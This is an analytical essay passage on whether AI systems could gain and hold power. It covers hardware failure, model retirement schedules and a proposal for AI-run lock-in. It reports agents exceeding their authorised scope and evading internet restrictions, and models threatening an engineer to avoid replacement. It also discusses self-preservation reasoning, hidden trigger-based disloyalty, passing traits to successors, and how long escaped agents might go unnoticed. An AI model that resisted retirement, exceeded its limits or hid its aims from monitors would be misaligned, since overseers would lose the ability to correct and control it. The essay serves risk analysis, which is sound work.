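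Checking a long task in stages is much more efficient than repeating the whole task. Suppose an operator divides the 120-hour task into ten 12-hour stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and can detect and undo a failed stage. With up to ten attempts at each stage, the chance of completing all ten is 99%. This takes about 20 attempts on average, equivalent to 240 hours of human work. The agents are no more reliable than before, but a mistake now means repeating one stage instead of the whole project.

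Jarred Sumner's 2026 port of Bun was a large project that suited this method. Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Porting a program means rewriting it for a different language or environment while preserving what it does. AI agents did the work over 11 days in about 50 workflows, or organised sequences of tasks, with one engineer supervising.

The project's 11 days contained 264 hours, which would take a full-time employee more than six weeks to work. The project could continue that long because new instances took over from old ones and the code held the results, so no instance had to stay coherent for all 11 days. If the workflows had run one after another without a break, they would have averaged a little over five hours each. The average could have been higher only if some overlapped.

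Porting a program is also an unusually favourable task for agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, so agents can compare the two and run the same tests on both. A failed change is easy to reverse, and nobody is trying to sabotage the work. The supervising engineer could set the direction and decide what to do when the agents got stuck.

Other work at AI companies also relies on many instances. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives further figures from OpenAI's study. Agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from half a day earlier in the year. That is about 46 hours of work in every 24, which is possible only because agents work in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth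 were running at least 16.

A person who directs 16 agents still needs sleep, and may become the slowest part of the process. The agents can continue overnight if they can check their own work, but if they need her judgement, they will wait until morning or continue in a direction she would have rejected. An AI system seeking power without human help would have to supply that judgement itself, with no existing program to check its work against and with opponents trying to make it fail.

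## Hardware: a training run on 16,384 chips

Agents can keep working only while their computers do. Companies seldom publish how often their AI hardware breaks down, but Meta did in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on a model with 405 billion parameters. Training, the process that produces a model's weights, used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, graphics processors (GPUs) built for data centres. Meta has since published figures for larger clusters.

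### A breakdown every three hours

During 54 days of training, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update software. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faults in the GPUs and their memory alone caused roughly 60%, and most of the rest came from software bugs, network equipment and unplanned maintenance.

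A single chip was much more reliable than the cluster. The chips worked for about 2,400 chip-years in total, so each had a fault about once in nine years, or once in six if every unexpected stop counts. Most employees fall ill more often than that. But the chips worked in lockstep and exchanged results, so one fault could stop all of them. Their hazard rates therefore added up, like the competing risks of the first section, and one fault per chip every nine years became about five a day across the cluster. The failure rates of network links add up in the same way. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would first fail within half an hour.

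Even so, the Llama 3 cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because the job regularly saved its state in checkpoints from which it could resume. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes this routine on a smaller run with 480 GPUs in 60 servers. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team replaced the failed server with one of four spares and restarted from the latest checkpoint, losing only the work done since then.

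Saving often means losing less work after a failure, but each save takes time. If a save takes c minutes, saves are τ minutes apart and failures are M minutes apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly

c/τ + τ/(2M),

which is smallest when τ = √(2cM). With a failure every 3.1 hours and an assumed 30 seconds per save, the best interval is about 14 minutes and the loss is about 7%, not counting the time needed to restart. In Meta's case, all losses together came to less than 130 hours, or under 17 minutes per stop.

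A checkpoint restores a training run exactly, because nothing outside the cluster depended on the lost minutes. But an agent restored during a negotiation would forget every message it had sent since the last checkpoint.

On the other hand, a training run is close to the worst case for hardware failure. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run, and when one instance crashes, the others continue. At the rate of interruptions in the Llama 3 run, a server with eight chips would go almost nine months between stops.

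### Larger clusters and silent errors

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on about 32,000 GPUs in Meta's newer clusters stopped 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3. Engineers had fixed particular faults and removed malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. ByteDance did about as well, with 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

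| Meta's training runs | Average time between failures | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| About 32,000 GPUs | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| About 100,000 GPUs, everything restarts | 18 minutes | 44% |
| About 100,000 GPUs, only the affected group restarts | 18 minutes | 80% |

At 100,000 GPUs, failures came every 18 minutes and restarting with ordinary checkpointing took 10, which left only 8 minutes for training. Meta divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the others keep training, which cuts the delay to about 3 minutes. So a very large cluster can avoid constant interruption, but only if its designers prevent one failure from stopping everything.

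Errors that nobody notices are harder to deal with, because a checkpoint may preserve them. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong number without warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two during Gemini training. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, numerical errors, including silent corruption, stopped training 37 times, and engineers traced the errors to only seven servers. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 numbers out of two trillion had become enormous. Meta then built a tool that runs identical training on different servers and compares the results.

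### How long chips last

A 54-day record of fairly new chips cannot show when they will wear out, so the average of nine years between faults is not an estimate of how long a chip lasts. For comparison, about one thirty-year-old in a thousand dies each year in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live for about a thousand years on average, but the risk of death rises with age.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses a much longer record, from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of the 19,319 GPUs in its older batch, 4,220 failed, or 22%. Many failed after about three and a half years of use, and some parts of the machine had more failures than others. The failures were typical of faulty resistors on the circuit boards, so one type of poor component probably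 caused many GPUs to fail at a similar age. Titan's GPUs are long out of date, but they show that software that doesn't age can still depend on hardware that wears out.

Estimates of how long current AI chips last range from one year to more than eight. The lowest, one to three years, comes from someone who claimed to be an architect at Google's parent company and whose name Tom's Hardware could not verify. The highest comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips. He said its GPUs can last eight years or longer, according to the Russian news report *Nvidia* (2026).

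How long owners keep their chips in use is better evidence. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. In a16z's *Surviving the AI Sprint*, Google's Amin Vahdat said that Google's own AI chips were still fully used after seven or eight years. These statements suggest that a life of one to three years is too pessimistic. However, they describe machines still in service and leave out how many chips failed or needed new parts.

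Owners may also retire working chips because better ones are available. Behind the Balance Sheet, an investment newsletter, quotes Amazon as saying it retired some servers early because AI technology was developing faster. Fortune (2026) reports an investor's argument that AI hardware stops paying for itself well before the end of the five or six years over which large cloud companies write it off. An AI system that wanted only to survive could keep using obsolete chips, but one with rivals would fall behind if those rivals bought new ones. Moving to new chips also takes work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists problems in an early training run on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, including software that did not yet support them.

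If chips last eight years, an AI system that held power for a century would have to replace all its hardware about a dozen times.

### Three copies and someone to repair them

The weights can outlast any chip if copies exist elsewhere. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an AI-run institution could last for millions of years, partly by using two techniques to make the weights outlast the chips.

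Digital error correction deals with small faults. Suppose a computer stores each binary digit three times and goes by the majority. If each copy has an independent probability p of being wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If each stored copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and among five copies about 0.001%. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less extra storage. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer is used in the next step. The extra hardware per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one with a million. This would catch most silent data corruption, provided the machines did not share the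 same fault.

No code helps if an earthquake destroys the whole building. For that, the three researchers propose redundancy, which means keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost. Suppose there are three stores, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction a year, and someone replaces any lost store at the end of the year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. Over a century, the result depends heavily on the repairs and on the independence of the risks:

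| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy within a century |
|---|---|
| Three stores, repaired yearly | 0.01% |
| Three stores, never repaired | 25% |
| Ten stores, never repaired | 1% |
| Three stores, repaired yearly, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of an event that destroys all three | 9.5% |

Three stores with repairs are about a hundred times safer than ten without. But even a small risk shared by all the stores outweighs all the other risks, and adding more stores of the same kind doesn't reduce it. Shared causes of failure are common in practice. In Meta's newer cluster, a bug in the storage drives' built-in software made an increasing number of them fail, much as the resistors did in Titan.

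Forethought acknowledges that errors are independent only on a small scale, and concludes that only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could destroy an institution with many copies. In a bid for power, intelligent action is the main danger, and redundancy gives little protection against an enemy who knows where the copies are.

### The people who keep the machines running

Someone also has to repair the hardware. The Llama 3 report says that keeping the training job going took significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. That figure doesn't measure repair work, because software can move a job off a broken server without repairing the server. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2–5% a month, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If machines dropped out at that rate and nobody repaired them, half would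 be gone within one to three years.

AI hardware also depends on people far outside the data centre. The Llama 3 chips alone could draw about 11 megawatts, and when they all started or stopped at once, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. New chips depend on an even longer chain of suppliers. One company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

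An AI system's survival therefore depends on workers who get tired and can refuse to work. Shifts make up for the tiredness, but refusal is a more serious threat to the system. A cluster would weaken over months or years if technicians stopped repairing it, but grid workers who cut off its electricity could stop it as soon as its backup power ran out.

One reply is that owners have their own reasons to keep the machines running. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an October 2026 interview that the company would probably keep using its GPUs after writing off their full cost, because computing power remained scarce (quoted in Feeley 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). An AI system would benefit from such maintenance without having to persuade or pay anyone. But owners maintain the hardware for whatever model is most useful to them,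 so their maintenance protects the machines better than it protects any particular model. They would also have no such reason to maintain machines that an AI system was using against them.

Another reply is that robots may come to do the work. Forethought assumes AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and so assumes that AI no longer depends on human workers. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's means of acting on the world will matter greatly, but leave forecasts about robotics out of their report. Besides the data centre, robots would have to maintain power stations, chip factories and a supply of new robots.

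Software already does much of the diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. Other automated systems removed or restarted faulty servers. People still had to investigate many of the numerical errors, and replacing broken parts is a different kind of task from diagnosis.

An AI system might not need human help for a long time, however, because it could manage with fewer and fewer machines. If it needed only a tenth of a cluster, it could run for roughly four to nine years without repairs at IBM's failure rates, as long as the power stayed on and the machines did not fail more often as they aged. That might be long enough to win power, but holding it for generations would require new chips and people or robots to install them. The need for maintenance therefore limits an AI system most over long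 periods, when freedom from aging and death would otherwise help it most.

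## Operators and new versions: how AI systems are paused, retired and replaced

The companies that maintain AI hardware also decide which model runs on it, and they often change models long before the chips wear out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) presented GPT-5.5 as the company's smartest model so far. On 14 October, less than six months later, OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT and from its coding tool Codex, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements. No hardware had failed and the weights worked as well as in April, but OpenAI had newer models to offer.

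### How long a version stays in service

Developers mainly offer their models to people through apps such as ChatGPT and to other companies' software through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns the model's answers. The API retirement dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which covers the Claude models, and OpenAI's equivalent page.

| Version | Released | Left ChatGPT | End of API service | Time in the API |
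|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 32 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 (planned) | 17 months |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14 October 2026 | No date set | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | – | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | – | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
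| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | – | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |

The six versions with an end date last about 19 months in the API on average. The four OpenAI models lasted about nine months on average in ChatGPT, and GPT-5.1 lasted only four. Dictators average twelve years in power, nearly eight times the API figure and about sixteen times the ChatGPT figure.

Anthropic's full list gives a similar result to the seven well-known models, which are not a fair sample. From early 2024 to late 2025, the company put a date in each new model's technical name, usually one within a few days of its release. Anthropic has now retired ten of these models, after an average of about 16 months. The shortest-lived lasted a year, and the longest-lived, the small and cheap Claude 3 Haiku, lasted just over two. The first Claude model lasted 20 months, from March 2023 to November 2024, according to endoflife.date.

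The average lifespan of retired models is too low an estimate for all models if longer-lived ones are still running. The stock-market data on companies has the same problem. It does not affect the four Claude models dated between February and August 2025, because all four have been retired, each after 12 or 13 months.

Because versions have such similar lifespans, their hazard rate is close to zero in the first year and then rises steeply. By the definition in the first section, a version is therefore not ageless, although its weights may be. Nothing in the version decays, but it becomes less useful compared with newer models, and the operator needs its hardware for them. Anthropic says that it currently retires models to free capacity for new releases, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give a similar reason for removing older models that few people use.

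This reason for retiring models could weaken if computing power became plentiful, since operators might then keep old versions running for years. Anthropic hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, but it has not promised to keep any current model in service beyond November 2027.

The pace of new releases has the opposite effect. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, a week later on 29 September.

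Service dates are an imperfect measure of how long a version could act. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may keep using it after public access ends. A version's name can also stay the same while its weights change. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times, and the two editions that remain in the API date from August and November 2024, so neither will have run for the full 32 months.

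### What retirement stops and what it keeps

When a developer retires a model, requests to it fail and no new instances start, so that version can no longer answer questions or pursue goals. Its weights may still exist. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company existed. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they expressed about future models. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

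Preserving a model does little to help it gain power if it is no longer in use. Unlike a deposed king in exile, who can still write letters and raise money, a stored model can't act. If Anthropic restarted Claude 3 Opus in 2040, the model's knowledge of the world would end in about 2023.

The promise also depends on the company's survival. Listed companies have a half-life of about ten years, and a buyer or liquidator might not feel bound by it. OpenAI has no comparable commitment in its retirement policy, although it sometimes lets business customers pay for dedicated access to a model after the official shutdown.

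Keeping copies in several places does not help against retirement. One operator controls every copy and can leave all of them unused.

Operators announce retirements in advance so that customers have time to adapt their software. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI promises at least six months for most models in its API, though it may act faster for safety or legal reasons. A model that could read the announcement and was trying to stay in service would have the same time to prepare.

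### How GPT-4o came back and left again

Users can sometimes delay a model's retirement. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected strongly, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

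OpenAI withdrew one update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too agreeable. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says the model was known for pleasing people and that some users had grown attached to it. According to Quartz (2026), some called it a best friend or a mirror of themselves because it so often approved of their choices.

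The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably several hundred thousand people. The figure understates demand, since only subscribers could choose GPT-4o and they had to select it in place of the standard model. Users petitioned to keep the model, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Business customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

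Software companies kept access for longer. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would end API access to one chat-only edition in February 2026. Other editions stayed available, and the last of the main ones is due to close in January 2027, almost a year and a half after the first attempt to withdraw the model.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to stay in service. Its training had made it pleasant to talk to, and users who liked it pushed to keep it. Still, the episode shows how an AI system could stay in service longer without any technical trick, by making enough people want to keep it. Supporters likewise help keep a ruler in power while he can reward them. But GPT-4o's supporters had no control over the servers, and their numbers shrank as most users switched to other models.

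Some of what users liked about GPT-4o carried over into later models. OpenAI says that their feedback shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it withdrew GPT-4o only once those improvements were in place. OpenAI chose which of the old model's traits to pass on, and it has continued to adjust them. In October 2026 it changed GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to make the answers less flattering.

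### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the weights. In August 2025 it released two smaller models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone could download and run. OpenAI can stop offering those files, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made. Weights that were stolen, or that a model had copied to a computer outside its operator's control, would be just as hard to recall.

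A version may last much longer if many operators run it independently. Suppose each operator has a 50% chance of stopping each year. The chance that a single operator is still running the model after ten years is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. With 1,000 operators deciding independently, the chance that at least one is still running it is about 62%. Their decisions would not be fully independent, because a better free model would give all of them a reason to switch at once. But a few hobbyists or neglected servers might be enough to keep an old model running.

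Survival of this kind does not amount to a sustained effort to gain power, because each copy has an operator who can change its instructions or switch it off, and copies doing unrelated jobs are not pursuing one plan. An escaped model with a plan would still need computers and electricity, and it would fall further behind newer models every few months.

Even a model whose weights the developer has not published can have more than one operator. Amazon and Google run some Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates. A developer that needed to stop such a model quickly would have to rely on its contracts with the other operators.

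### Pauses in 2026

An operator can also pause a system. OpenAI did so several times between July and September 2026, after agents acted outside the scope it had assigned them.

The first case came in July, when agents in an evaluation did this for about three days. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the activity had ended, that the agents were probably its own. It then moved to contain them. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

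In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around a restriction. It also said it would suspend all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

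OpenAI continued to release other models. Its changelog up to mid-November lists GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model called GPT-6.1 Terra and a specialised security model, but no GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have finished training the released models before the pause, so their release does not show that the suspended training has restarted.

The pauses are good evidence that an operator can interrupt its own systems and will sometimes accept commercial costs to do so. But in the July case, about nine days passed between the first unauthorised activity and the discovery of who was responsible. If discovery came at a constant rate with that average delay, agents would escape notice for a month only about 4% of the time. One case is a weak basis for an estimate, though, and nobody can count the cases that operators never discovered. Agents that tried to hide might also last longer than others.

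Automatic monitoring may shorten the delay. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to software developers in September, it added a system that checks agents for signs of misbehaviour as they work and can stop a conversation for review. Such a system ends or suspends one instance at a time, whereas the pauses in August and September affected whole training runs.

A pause does no direct harm to a version of an AI system, because it can resume exactly where it stopped. But the rest of the world keeps going during the pause, and people will watch the system more closely once it resumes, so it would lose any advantage of surprise.

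### Death or succession

Replacing a version resembles death only if its instances share an aim that the next version lacks. An instance with no aim beyond its own conversation loses nothing when operators retire its version.

To users, replacement looks like a smooth succession. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that conversations begun with a retired model continue on a newer one. The newer model takes over the old one's position and records, but not its weights, which hold most of a model's tendencies. A preserved copy of the old model keeps those tendencies but loses the position.

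An AI version replaced by a successor with other aims loses everything, though there need be no fighting or interregnum. Dictators often have some say in who follows them, and their regimes usually survive their natural deaths even if their programmes do not. An AI version has no formal say in its replacement. Its operator chooses the successor and may have built it specifically to remove a trait of the old version.

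Some versions might resist replacement. In several tests, including those in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models shown information that they were about to be replaced sometimes acted to prevent it, for example by threatening to expose an engineer's secret.

#### Salib's argument against building a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib, who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argued from this conflict that a capable AI system would have good reason not to build a more capable one. Many accounts of AI risk assume that it would, and that each new system would do the same until the result was far beyond human control. But a more capable successor with different goals would threaten the first system in the same way that it threatens people. If nobody has found a reliable way to give an AI system the intended goals, the first system cannot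 be sure of its successor's goals either.

The argument turns on how likely the successor is to share the old version's aims. Call that chance q. If the old version would achieve its aims with probability a by itself, and a successor that shared them would do so with probability b, building the successor is worthwhile only when

q × b > a.

Suppose a version has a 10% chance of success by itself and its successor would have a 50% chance. The version should build the successor if q is above 20%. If the version already had a 45% chance, it should build the successor only if q is above 90%. So the systems with the best chance of succeeding by themselves have the most reason to refuse to build a successor.

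Service lives of 12 to 16 months considerably weaken Salib's argument, which applies best to an AI system that can remain in place if it builds nothing. A version that its operator will retire next year has a value of *a* close to zero, whatever it does. People or other AI systems will build the next model anyway, and a version that refused to help would lose its only chance to influence the result. It might therefore do better to help and try to pass on its aims.

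An AI system might also find the problem easier than people do. It could test changes on copies of itself, and it might improve its hardware or tools without changing its weights. But a system able to build a successor may not be able to predict that successor's goals.

OpenAI's agents already do part of the research that leads to new models, and they show no sign of refusing for Salib's reason. That may be because current models have no stable aims to protect or do not reason about their successors in this way, so their participation is weak evidence about what more capable systems would do.

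#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An old version might influence its successor without planning to. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models have written. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such text can pass on a trait of the older model even when no reader would notice the trait in the text.

Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write long lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training.

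The same method also passed on a more worrying trait. Training a model to write insecure computer code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A student trained on number lists from a teacher trained this way gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, while students of normal teachers almost never did. This happened even though the researchers had also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

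This happens because the teacher and student start as copies of one base model, with the same weights. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly, which affects everything it writes, including lists of numbers. When the student learns to imitate those lists, its weights move in a similar direction. The researchers proved a version of this mathematically. They showed that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output cannot move the student further from the teacher, whatever the output is about.

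This is some evidence that continuity can survive replacement. A version's tendencies could pass to its successor even if the operator inspected the training data and found nothing wrong, a form of influence with no counterpart in hereditary monarchy.

However, the trait generally failed to pass between models with different bases. For example, a student built on Qwen did not pick up the preferences of a teacher built on an OpenAI model. Versions separated by a small update, such as successive GPT-5 versions, may share a base, though developers rarely say so. When a developer trains a new base from scratch, traits probably can't pass to the new model this way.

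The traits in the experiments, a fondness for owls and a general tendency to give harmful answers, were also much simpler and less specific than a plan to gain control of a company through named allies by a certain year. The students learned from a single teacher's output, while a commercial model learns from a huge mixture of sources and then goes through further training that may weaken or reverse what it picked up. Nobody has shown that a model can choose which of its traits to pass on in this way. Operators can also take the fairly simple precaution of not training a model on the output of another with the same base.

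#### Repeated handovers

Even if each version is fairly likely to pass an aim on to the next, the aim is less likely to survive many replacements. If each version serves for 16 months, twelve years in power would take nine versions and eight handovers. If the chance that the aim survives each handover is q, the chance that it survives all eight is q⁸.

| Chance that an aim survives one handover | After 12 years (8 handovers) | After a century (74 handovers) |
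|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 92% | 48% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 93% |

These figures assume that each handover is independent and that a lost aim never returns. An operator that wanted to preserve an aim could compare each new version with the original and correct any difference, which would make the aim much more likely to survive. An operator that wanted to remove it could do so at the first handover. As long as people train the next version, the aim's survival depends more on them than on the machine.

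### Long plans in a short time

Each of the ten retired Claude models with dated names lasted less than 26 months. A version that stays in service for 16 months cannot carry out a three-year plan by itself. The plan would have to pass to at least two successors, or the version would have to get its weights out of its operator's control. Either adds a risk of failure that a dictator with twelve years in power would not face.

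A version may be able to do more than its calendar time in use suggests. In 16 months, an agent that worked ten times as fast as a person could do about 13 years of human work, which is roughly as long as the average dictator stays in power, and many copies could do far more. Writing software or analysing documents can go this quickly, but a bid for power is likely to include steps that can't, such as winning the trust of officials, building a factory or waiting for an election.

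A known retirement date might also make a version act sooner. OpenAI usually announces the shutdown date of a model in its API at least six months ahead, whereas Alexander's generals could not know when he would die. A version aiming to prevent its replacement would have little reason to wait for a stronger position, and might act even with a poor chance of success, because it would have no chance after retirement. Short service lives could therefore lead to more attempts, but earlier and weaker ones that operators would be more likely to stop.

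Retirement doesn't protect against an AI system that controls its own servers, because nobody else can then decide to replace it. But the system has to gain that control before it is retired, or through successors that share its aim. An ageless ruler would lose little by waiting several years for a better opportunity, but most versions of an AI system are retired sooner than that.

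## A proposal for an AI-run institution that lasts millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI-run institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it controlled its own servers, the power stations and the armed forces. Lock-in means a state of affairs that has become very likely to last for a very long time.

No institution in history has come close to lasting millions of years. To have an even chance of lasting even one million, an institution would need a risk of collapse of about 0.00007% a year. The empires in Arbesman's data collapsed at about 6,500 times that rate. Since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can't argue from precedent, they look at why governments have fallen and ask whether AGI could remove the causes.

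### Storage, loyalty and dominance

The argument makes three claims about a world that has AGI:

1. An institution could store a detailed record of its values without losing any of it.
2. It could build AI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stops them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could prevent anyone from disrupting it.

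Error correction and distant copies would protect the record, but even a perfectly preserved text can be hard to apply. Forethought gives the example of the Bible, whose authors nobody can now ask about technologies they never saw. The three researchers therefore suggest storing a mind, so that later generations could ask it new questions. It could be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. The institution's values could be almost anything, such as making decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or honouring a particular religion.

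The second claim depends on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but the three researchers argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The institution would need AI systems only as capable as humans. If it were dominant, it could forbid rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and their designers could test them for as long as they liked. The founders might also accept an AI system whose values were merely close to theirs, because the alternative is to hand control to one generation of human successors after another.

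Dominance would protect the institution from most of what has brought governments down. Forethought lists foreign intervention, aging and death, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. The three researchers call the size of death's effect unclear, citing both Caplan and Sandberg. An institution that removed only death would still face the other threats, as an ageless dictator would. The proposal relies at least as much on loyal AI workers as on freedom from death. These workers would replace the soldiers and officials whose defection has ended many regimes.

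The most extreme version of the proposal assigns each person an AI system that watches them all the time. At 2022 prices, hardware roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world economic output. Forethought cites estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A decade at the fast rate would bring the cost down to about 2% of 2022 output, but at the slow rate the cost would still exceed that year's entire output. The three researchers think much less surveillance would be enough, provided the institution stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength or escaping into space. They are less sure about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage where power is centralised.

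Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Forethought cites Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation in a century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Large asteroids and eruptions threaten people worldwide mainly by blocking sunlight. An AI civilisation should do better because it could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the skies cleared.

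### Why a perfect copy could still change its aims

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but an AI system that acts in the world has to learn, and learning may change its goals. If designers could keep the goals in a separate part of the system, learning would not affect those goals. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AGI's values are too, new experiences could occasionally shift them. The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. For example, an institution with orders to protect its citizens might have to decide whether a digital mind is a citizen.

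Forethought proposes several remedies for value drift, of which four matter most:

| Remedy | What the institution does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies | Starts an unused copy of the original mind and asks it to decide hard cases | The copy first has to learn about the world, and a biased briefing can mislead it |
| Frequent resets | Returns working systems to a tested state | Some jobs need years of memory |
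| Supervision | Has copies with less exposure to the job check the work | They may miss a mistake that they do not understand |
| Majority votes | Asks many copies with slightly different backgrounds and follows the majority | All the copies may make the same mistake |

Suppose the institution faces a difficult decision in its fifty-thousandth year. It starts several copies of the original mind, none of which has had time to drift. Each gets a different summary of the evidence, or hears the arguments in a different order, and then they discuss the question. If their answers depend on the order, the institution knows the briefing is affecting the result. But the copies have fifty thousand years of history to catch up on, and someone has to choose what to tell them. Forethought suggests copies could advise on how to brief other copies, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

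Majority voting protects well against random drift. If each of 21 copies has an independent 10% chance of having drifted on some question, the chance that most of them have is less than one in 700,000. But suppose each question also has a 1% chance of involving an argument that wrongly persuades every copy that hears it. All 21 would then vote for the same mistake, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Across 100 such questions, the chance of at least one shared mistake is 63%.

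A copy that has not heard the argument may notice if the others move away from the original values. But its objection does not prove that they have drifted, since it might agree with them if it knew what they know. A cautious institution could choose a safe option and keep its systems away from whatever caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could ban philosophical inquiry and then technological progress. That would make drift much less likely, but it might prevent the institution from leaving the Earth before the aging Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in a billion years or more.

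Drift could also be hard to detect. A disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Forethought proposes supervising the system closely whenever such a signal appears and inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. The three researchers think an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop AGI transparent enough for such inspection, though nobody has done so.

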